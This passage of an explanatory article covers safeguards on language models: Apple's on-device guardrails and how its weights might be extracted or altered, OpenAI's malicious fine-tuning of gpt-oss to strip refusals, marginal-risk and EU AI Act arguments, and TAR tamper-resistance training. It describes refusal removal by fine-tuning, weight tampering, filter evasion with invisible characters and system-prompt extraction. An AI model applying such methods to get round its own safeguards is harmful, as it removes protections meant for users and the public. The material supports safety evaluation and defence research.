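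Other developers on the forum had worse trouble. One found that a test version of the system blocked "What is the capital of France?" but answered the same question about Gondor and Westeros. Another, who was building a camping assistant, reported that the guardrails blocked more than half of all prompts, including ones about purifying water. People post on such forums when something has gone wrong, so these reports are weak evidence of how often the guardrails misfire overall. The France problem was gone in the next test version, and Apple could fix it for everyone who installed that version without any action from the apps' developers.

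### Adapters, and the copies Apple gave to developers

For a time, developers could also change how the model behaved by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Apple used a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves each of the model's weight matrices $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million weights. Apple's adapters had rank 32, so $B$ would have 2,000 rows and 32 columns, and $A$ 32 rows and 2,000 columns. Together they would contain 128,000 numbers, about 3% as many as $W$. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page, a finished adapter took up about 160 MB, and 100 to 1,000 examples were enough to teach a simple task.

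Anyone in Apple's developer programme could train and test an adapter, but needed Apple's permission to put it in a released app. Training an adapter is a form of fine-tuning, so it could weaken the model's refusals, and Apple told developers to test their adapters for safety. If an adapter in a released app did weaken refusals, the guardrails still offered some protection, because the adapter ran inside the framework.

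But developers needed the model to train an adapter, so Apple's training kit included the base model's files. Any member of the programme who accepted the terms could download them and run the model on a Mac or a Linux machine. The guardrails are part of Apple's operating systems, so a developer using Linux would presumably have had only the safeguards trained into the model. For these developers, the model was much closer to an open-weight release, because they were restricted by a licence agreement rather than the technical barrier iPhone owners faced.

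In the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, Apple's staff confirmed that the 2026 operating systems no longer support adapters, but gave no reason. The last training kit does not work with these systems. As a result, developers do not get copies of the newer models, but anyone who downloaded the 2025 files may still have them.

### What keeps the weights sealed

A vendor can protect a model on a user's phone by encrypting the weights, so a copy of the file is useless without the key. If the encryption fails, or the vendor never applied any, anyone who can copy the file can run the model on another machine without the guardrails built into the phone's operating system.

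Vendors have often neglected to protect model weights stored on devices. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun and colleagues found that people could routinely extract models from Android apps. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), Agyemang, Asante and colleagues similarly studied the small models that Apple builds into its operating systems for jobs such as sorting text messages and predicting when a battery will finish charging. They collected 1,137 model files, found readable weights in 368 of them, and recognised no encryption in any of the weight formats they examined. More than half of the files came from system software that Apple distributes publicly, so obtaining those did not require breaking into a phone.

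The count of 368 depends partly on a loose test. The researchers sampled each weights file to see whether it contained plausible numbers, and 43 of the 281 that passed did so only because all the sampled numbers were identical. But they sampled only a small part of each file, so they may also have missed readable weights. More importantly, they did not study Apple's language model. Apple may protect it better than a battery predictor, which nobody has much reason to steal.

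Encryption protects the weights only while they are in storage. The phone has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the operating system could then copy them from memory. Hardware-protected execution is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights and running the model in a part of the chip that the operating system cannot read. Phones mostly use these protected areas for small jobs, such as handling payment keys. A language model is harder to fit because it needs hundreds of megabytes or more.

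Signed system software protects the controls. When an Apple device starts up, it checks a cryptographic seal on the part of storage that holds the operating system, which stays read-only while the device runs. Someone who defeats this check can replace the models or the software that applies the guardrails.

Agyemang and colleagues tested what happens then, using a "jailbroken" virtual iPhone, meaning one with Apple's restrictions already removed. They changed 16 bytes of a model that helps decide how to present suggestions, which reversed its prediction on seven of eight test inputs. This is less dramatic than it sounds because the model's entire weights file was only 208 bytes. More importantly, the system loaded the altered file without an error. They found no check on individual model files, only the seal on the system as a whole.

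Restarting the device restored the original model, but an attacker who also controlled the start-up process could make the change permanent. Someone with full administrative access to an ordinary iPhone who had not broken the seal could read every model but not alter those in the sealed system. Read access would be enough for a person who wants answers from Apple's language model without guardrails, if they could take a usable copy of the weights elsewhere.

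Apple fixes problems through updates. On Macs, the AI files have come with the operating system. *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) found 23 disk images of these files, totaling 7.2 GB, in one version of macOS. Apple's staff promised developers that the company would keep updating both the model and its safety system. A phone that stops receiving updates keeps its old guardrails and any faults in them. No update can reach a copy of the weights that has left the phone.

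These protections have to withstand more than the ones that guard weights on a developer's servers. A thief has to get into Anthropic's systems without being noticed, while an iPhone's owner already has the device and can work on it in private for years. Only one person needs to succeed and publish the weights. A vendor that relied on these protections to keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it would be taking a large risk.

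### What a phone can afford

A phone also limits which runtime controls a vendor can use, mainly because its memory is small. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that top-end phones can run models of up to about 4 billion weights at 4 bits each, which take up about 2 GB of memory.

Apple's 20-billion-weight model stays in flash storage, where the phone keeps photos and apps. For each request, the phone loads only the weights it is likely to need into working memory. Flash is too slow to swap weights for every token, so the model selects a set at the start and changes it only occasionally while generating text. A second large model, such as a reward model for reranking, would compete for the same working memory.

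Reranking would also take time and power. Suppose a phone with a 13 watt-hour battery draws 5 watts while generating 30 tokens a second. These are round numbers, not measurements of a particular phone. The table compares a single 150-token answer (about 110 words) with best-of-4.

| | One answer | Best-of-4, one draft after another |
|---|---|---|
| Writing time | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Wait before the user sees any text | Under a second | 20 seconds, plus scoring |
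| Energy | 25 joules | 100 joules, plus scoring |
| Battery used by 100 requests | 5% | 21%, plus scoring |
| Extra memory for a reward model of the same size, at 2 bits per weight | None | 0.75 GB |

The phone could save time by writing all four drafts at once. It spends much of the time reading the weights from memory, and each reading can serve all four drafts. The wait might then fall to between 5 and 20 seconds. But each draft needs its own working memory, and few people would accept even the shorter wait for a suggested reply to a text message.

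A small filter takes far less time. Agyemang and colleagues measured Apple's text-message classifiers at 13 to 52 milliseconds per message, about 1% or less of the five seconds in the example. They used the virtual iPhone, so a real one may be faster or slower, and a filter for many kinds of harm would probably need a larger model. Still, the difference is large enough to make filters a much more natural choice for phones. *LiteLMGuard* also uses a filter, and its design assumes that the phone can run the filter's own model. A linear probe like the one Anthropic uses on Claude would need even less computation.

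Unlike best-of-4, a filter has no other draft to fall back on, so false alarms like the ones about France and Judd Trump are more frustrating.

Small filters can also be easy to fool. Agyemang and colleagues inserted invisible characters into 20 test messages and changed how one of Apple's text-message filters classified 13 of them. That filter sorts promotions from other messages and is not one of the language model's guardrails, but it shows a risk of putting any filter on a phone, which is that attackers can practise on a copy in private, as they can with Llama Guard.

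### Sealed and open models on the same phone

Google distilled Gemini Nano from its larger Gemini models and compressed it to 4 bits per weight, according to *On-Device Language Models* (2024). Google controls how Android phones run Gemini Nano. But it also publishes the weights of its Gemma models, some of which are small enough for the same phones, and anyone who downloads those weights decides how the model runs.

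Apple's own tests show how little separates the two kinds in ability. These are the scores of Apple's 2025 model before compression and of three open models of similar size:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics in several languages (MGSM) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 67.9 | 74.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 75.1 | 83.0 |

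Someone who wanted a small model without guardrails in 2025 did not need to break into an iPhone, because Qwen-3-4B was free to download and scored higher on both tests. Sealing Apple's model therefore did little to prevent deliberate misuse. Its main safety benefit is that ordinary users and app developers get a working filter without installing one.

The seal would matter much more if a vendor shipped phones with a model that was better than any open model at something dangerous. Apple's 2025 model was far less capable than that, and Apple advised developers not to rely on it for facts, mathematics or programming.

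According to Apple's *Foundation Models* documentation, an app can now use the same framework to send requests to both Apple's own model and an open-source model running on the phone. The permissive setting belongs to Apple's model, so Apple's guardrails may not check the other model's answers.

Strict guardrails give developers a reason to make that switch. On Apple's forum, the developer of an app for personal writing reported that the guardrails had rejected a journal entry about a violent crime against a friend. The developer considered sending such entries to a downloaded model whenever Apple's model refused them. The journal entry was harmless, but the downloaded model would also receive anything else Apple's guardrails blocked, with no filter unless the developer added one.

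## gpt-oss: judging a release with its safeguards removed

A company that publishes a model's weights has to judge whether the model is safe before release, because it can't repair the guardrails with an update as Apple can. OpenAI had to make this judgment in the summer of 2025 for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. In the model card, OpenAI accepted that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals or make them more harmful. OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

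OpenAI therefore tested how dangerous gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models, would be if someone removed its refusals and trained it further for harmful uses.

### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that refusal rates describe only the version the developer releases. On an OpenAI test made up of long questions about making and using biological weapons, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the team trained it to stop refusing, it scored above OpenAI's expert baseline.

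The team called their method malicious fine-tuning. They first used reinforcement learning to make the model comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version, which could use a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. OpenAI has not released either version.

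The imagined attacker had expertise in machine learning, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team used OpenAI's own training software, which few outsiders could match.

Biology and cybersecurity are two of the three areas that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The third is AI that speeds up AI research, which the team left out because gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and a little extra training was unlikely to change this.

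A model reaches the framework's High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. In July 2025, a few weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI treated its hosted ChatGPT agent as High in biology and launched it with extra safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on such safeguards, so the High threshold works more like a limit on what can be released.

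### How the worst-case versions scored

The team compared its biology version with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below High. The table combines the team's results with those in the model card.

| Biology test | Expert score for comparison | Result |
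|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | 20% | The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the experts but was level with the other open models, within the margin of error. |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Every model beat the first figure and none beat the second. |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher baseline | Every model fell short of both. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was slightly ahead of R1-0528. |
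| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Every model fell short, but gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other open models, even before the extra training. |

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the practical-knowledge test and scored lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the worst-case versions scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a browser.

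These tests measure how well a model answers questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so a high score doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. A low score on finding laboratory errors is somewhat reassuring, since a novice would probably make many of them.

Extra training improved hacking ability much less. The team tested this with 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level puzzles, the trained model improved slightly, within the margin of error, and scored three percentage points below o3. No model broke into any of the team's five small simulated networks without hints.

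The gain was small partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not help. The browser hardly helped either, and the model did not try to use it 74% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early.

An attacker can also make many attempts. Wallace and colleagues modelled the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts as

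$$P(k) = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, $\alpha$ is 1. A smaller $\alpha$ means that the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so later attempts add less. With an invented $p$ of 0.2, twelve independent attempts would succeed 93% of the time, but with $\alpha$ at 0.5 the figure falls to 54%.

For gpt-oss on the professional puzzles, the fitted curve reached 75% after 367 attempts. That many failed attempts might reveal an attacker on a live system, but someone looking for flaws in a copy of an open-source program could make them all in private.

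### The decision and its outside reviewers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed these tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests. Wallace and colleagues report that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

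Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. One result was TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built from procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. These procedures were not available online, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

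METR (2025) reports that OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one passage about an unpublished draft but did not change its conclusions.

METR was most concerned about the High threshold itself. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The judgement that o3, and therefore the weaker gpt-oss, was below High seemed to depend heavily on this test. A reviewer had suggested dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it. Later, o3 also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, which supported the same judgement.

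METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but would not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss mostly trailed o3, but they have to trust OpenAI that o3 was below the High threshold.

The tests also provide little information about the unmodified gpt-oss model, which is what most people use. It resisted known jailbreaks about as well as OpenAI's hosted o4-mini, but was worse at putting an operator's instructions first. When a user's message tried to extract a secret system prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept it secret 83% of the time, compared with 99% for o4-mini. A safety prompt is therefore a weaker control on gpt-oss than on o4-mini. But a business that has the weights can fine-tune the model to resist the attacks it encounters.

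### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's second conclusion is an example of marginal-risk reasoning, which judges a release by how much danger it adds to what people can already get. Meta defended Muse Glimmer the same way. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than it had in OpenAI's earlier releases, because OpenAI would have few ways to intervene after release.

The argument is right that keeping a model private does not remove the models others have published, and that it denies ordinary users the benefits. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of realistic health conversations, which could matter to a clinic that can't send patient records to an outside server. But existing open models also reduce the benefit of a new release, because the clinic could use one of them if it were equally good.

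The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because the team did not give the others the same malicious training, which would have raised their worst-case scores. But the team compared only test scores, and acknowledged that models can also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune. gpt-oss-120b fits on one graphics chip with 80 GB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1, with its 671 billion weights, would need nine such chips at 8 bits per weight. A release can add risk by making an existing ability cheaper to use, even if the new model scores no higher than older ones.

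Another problem is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. Let $C_0$ be the ability of the best open model today and $C_i$ the ability of the best one after the $i$-th release. Each developer considers only its own step, $C_i - C_{i-1}$, but after $n$ releases the total change is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i - C_{i-1}) = C_n - C_0$$

If the dangerous level is 20 points above today's best model and every release adds two points, the tenth release reaches it. Each of the ten developers could truthfully say that its model added little. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI did so by asking whether gpt-oss could reach High at all.

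The baseline changed even during OpenAI's review. At first the main comparison was R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. After Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that they had advanced so far that gpt-oss would not significantly move the frontier. The case for release thus became stronger in a few weeks because two Chinese companies had released new models, even though gpt-oss itself was no safer.

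Whether to accept marginal-risk reasoning depends partly on how much developers influence one another. If Alibaba and Moonshot would publish their models whatever OpenAI did, OpenAI's restraint would achieve little. But if they treat American companies' releases as permission, each release adds to the risk by encouraging more. That added risk doesn't show up in a comparison of test scores, so the gpt-oss tests could not have measured it.

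### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models shows how quickly the baseline is rising. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of general ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the average was three months, or 7 points.

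The table shows some of the models on the index, with Epoch AI's estimates of the number of calculations used to train them.

| Model | Released | Weights public | Index score | Training calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | No | 147.3 | No estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | Yes | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | Yes | 145.8 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Yes | 140.8 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
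| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Yes | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Yes | 151.6 | No estimate |

On general ability, gpt-oss-120b was behind two open models that were already available, which supports OpenAI's view that it added little. But in January 2026, about nine months after the release of o3, the closed model OpenAI used as its upper reference point, the open model Kimi K2.5 matched it. The scores have error ranges around 10 points wide and do not measure biology in particular. Still, OpenAI's decision to stay below o3 delayed an open model at that level by less than half a year, and perhaps not at all.

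In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days. For each major open release, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on another general index. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the gap had grown to 93 days, because the gap widens by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Raschka noted that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so open models may be further behind the best that exists.

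The size of the measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model towards public questions, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks probably measure the gap more accurately.

Ergo shows a similar pattern. On a public programming test, Amazon (2026) reported 74.2% for Ergo and 71.3% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. On Amazon's own programming tasks, which it had kept out of Ergo's training data, Ergo scored 65.4 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3.

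Other measures fall within this range. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in hacking, where the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

A delay of a few months gives defenders some warning, because tests of closed models show what open ones will probably be able to do next. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High, for the first time. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could respond by strengthening the safeguards on a hosted service. If the gap in hacking ability stays at six or seven months, an open model could have similar abilities by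 about April 2027, with no safeguards that its developer could enforce. This estimate is rough because Barry's index and OpenAI's threshold measure different things.

Open models have moved far beyond the 2025 results. In August 2025, gpt-oss failed to break into even the easy simulated networks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

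### How a worst-case test ages

People's ability to use the gpt-oss weights has grown since August 2025, although the weights are the same. Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons why they may have underestimated the model. Their hacking data had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and other researchers had got better results with software that splits a task among several copies of a model. Many of the model's hacking failures came from poor planning and clumsy tool use, which better software around it might partly correct.

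A later user can also start from a model someone else has retrained. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publishes the result. An attacker could download that model without needing the start-up's budget. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case, though it is an ordinary use of open models.

The test's growing age may matter little for gpt-oss itself, because an attacker in December 2026 has much better open models to choose from. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists four major open releases between February and August 2026 alone. A developer whose model is the best available cannot rely on this reassurance. That developer's test has to remain valid until someone publishes a better model, and it has to allow for tools that nobody has built yet.

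Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods, such as training that resists fine-tuning. Until such methods work, a developer whose model reaches High in its worst-case version has little choice but to withhold the weights.

### What European law requires

Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The European Union regulates open models through its AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Models already on the market when the rules took effect, such as the original DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

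The Act exempts developers of open models from preparing the usual technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. Licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to get separate permission do not qualify. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but it does not have to publish the data itself. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

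The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can contest it. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or reach. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

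Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b used about half the threshold amount of computation. Kimi K2.5 used only slightly more, although it matched o3 on the general index. The presumption would therefore miss an open model about as capable as the closed one that OpenAI used as its reference point, and the Commission would have to notice such a model and designate it. The amount of computation is easy to define in a law, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it.

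The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI signed and Meta declined, but the Act binds both. The code calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks, such as fine-tuning, and says developers should take their release strategy into account. An input filter can therefore satisfy the code for a hosted model but not for an open-weight one. The code also mentions staged access, which includes withholding the weights at first, as a safeguard. It does not ban open releases or specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand.

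Marginal-risk reasoning appears in the code too. A developer does not have to meet the code's security commitments for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Guarding the weaker model would achieve little, because a thief could get a better one for free. Each stronger open release can therefore remove the duty to protect some closed models.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use computation to decide who is responsible when someone modifies a model. Anyone who uses more than a third of the original training computation to modify a model becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties that cover the modification. Below that threshold, the modifier does not take on a provider's duties, and the original developer remains responsible for the model it released.

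A third of gpt-oss-120b's original training compute would be about 700,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, which would cost $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined might just reach that amount. Someone who only removes the refusals would use far less, so people who upload "uncensored" versions do not become providers under this rule. Other laws may still apply to them, and to anyone who uses such a model to commit a crime.

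The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market. A withdrawal order could cut off every European user of a hosted model, but for gpt-oss it would block only the official download.

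## TAR: training a model to resist fine-tuning

The only safeguards against someone who wants to misuse a copy of gpt-oss are the ones OpenAI trained into the weights, and OpenAI staff had removed the model's refusals in tests before the release. Several research groups have tried to train safeguards that are harder to remove. One of the most closely tested is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from August 2024.

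### Why refusals come off so easily

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo refusal training. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 or fewer examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, whereas developers use thousands or even millions of examples for safety training. Both models then complied with almost any harmful request, including kinds that were not in the examples. Ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fine-tuning on them cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. Ten other examples with no openly harmful content had a similar effect, so a filter on the training data might not have caught them.

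Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) later helped explain this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. When they gave Llama 2's chat version 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the version with no safety training begin its answers with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. The model had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining a request rarely go on to fulfil it, so safety training only had to teach it to begin with a refusal.

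Standard training has little effect beyond that opening. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once almost never produces a half-finished harmful answer that could lower its score.

This also makes the refusals quick to remove. Fine-tuning on an answer $y$ to a request $x$ minimises

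$$-\log p_\theta(y|x) = -\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A model with refusal training finds the first tokens of a compliant answer very improbable, so those tokens have the largest penalties and fine-tuning changes them most. In a test on Llama 2, harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

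Developers can try to train a model to suppress unsafe tokens later in an answer as well as at the start. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens at each position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 across three models with the paper's staged method, compared with 3.3 with a standard method. This helps against attacks that only get past the opening words, but fine-tuning can change the later tokens too.

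More recent open models are still easy to tamper with. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five with extra defences, against nine tampering methods. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for compliant, specific and convincing answers. Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74. These models had at most 8 billion weights, but two larger ones were no more resistant. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93.

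Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This rule excluded the attack that made Qwen3-8B most compliant, because it cut the model's score from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may comply with every request and still be of little use to a criminal.

### How TAR works

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained a model against simulated attacks on its weights. They mainly used this to protect unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest. They tried to remove knowledge about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights.

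The method starts with an ordinary unlearning step. The researchers assigned random vectors to the tokens in hazardous text and trained the model until its internal representations of those tokens pointed in the same directions as those vectors. Accuracy on four-choice questions about hazardous biology fell to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks easily reversed this, bringing accuracy back up to an average of 61.6%.

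TAR then adds two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning the current model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text. The outer loop measures how much the attack achieved, restores the weights from before the attack, and adjusts them so that a similar attack would achieve less. The researchers ran the outer loop 750 times. For biology, they simulated six types of attack, which differed in their data and in how fast they changed the weights.

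The outer loop looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of simulated attacks, $a$ is one of them, and $a(\theta)$ is the model's weights after that attack. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks. $D_{\text{TR}}$ is hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on, and the tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model still handles this text badly. $D_{\text{retain}}$ is text the model should still handle well, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the penalty for getting worse at it. The two $\lambda$s weight the two losses.

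The retain term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x) + \lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's internal representation of the text $x$, and $\theta_0$ is the weights after the ordinary unlearning step. The squared distance therefore penalizes changes in how the model represents harmless text.

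The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ turned out to matter a great deal. An obvious option is to make the attacker's own training loss as high as possible. When the researchers tried this, the model learned to disrupt only the attacker's first few steps, and the attack soon recovered. They got better results by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

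$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Llama 3 chooses among 128,256 tokens, so $H$ can be at most $\log 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$, which means that the model considers every token equally likely. By the end of training, the simulated attacks left the model close to this state at all of their 64 steps.

TAR's outer loop finds the change that would improve the attacked model's safety score and applies it directly to the weights from before the attack. It uses this shortcut because calculating how each starting weight affects the outcome of a whole attack is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR also checks the model at several points during each attack, so one 64-step attack also provides the results of several shorter ones. The researchers needed eight Nvidia A100 chips for a fairly small model, and they expected larger models to be computationally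 challenging.

### What the first tests found

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology model against 26 fine-tuning attacks and the other two against 24. The attacks usually ran for 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated ones. The questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of expert knowledge closely related to dangerous work.

| Subject | Accuracy with no defence | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge lost |
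|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

These results were much better than those of other methods. In biology, none of the four alternatives kept average accuracy after attacks below 61%. But TAR's model lost an average of 10.6 points on general knowledge, while the alternatives lost at most about two. The developer can adjust this tradeoff by changing $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$. Lowering it from 4 to 1 raised the biology model's general knowledge score from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised its hazardous knowledge score after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

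People could still fine-tune the model for some harmless purposes. Training on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and hardly changed its score on hazardous biology. But a user whose data happened to include text on the blocked subject could badly damage the model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that this might make the method harder to use.

TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked on the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3. Before any tampering, jailbreaks worked more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the ordinary Llama 3 (14.7%).

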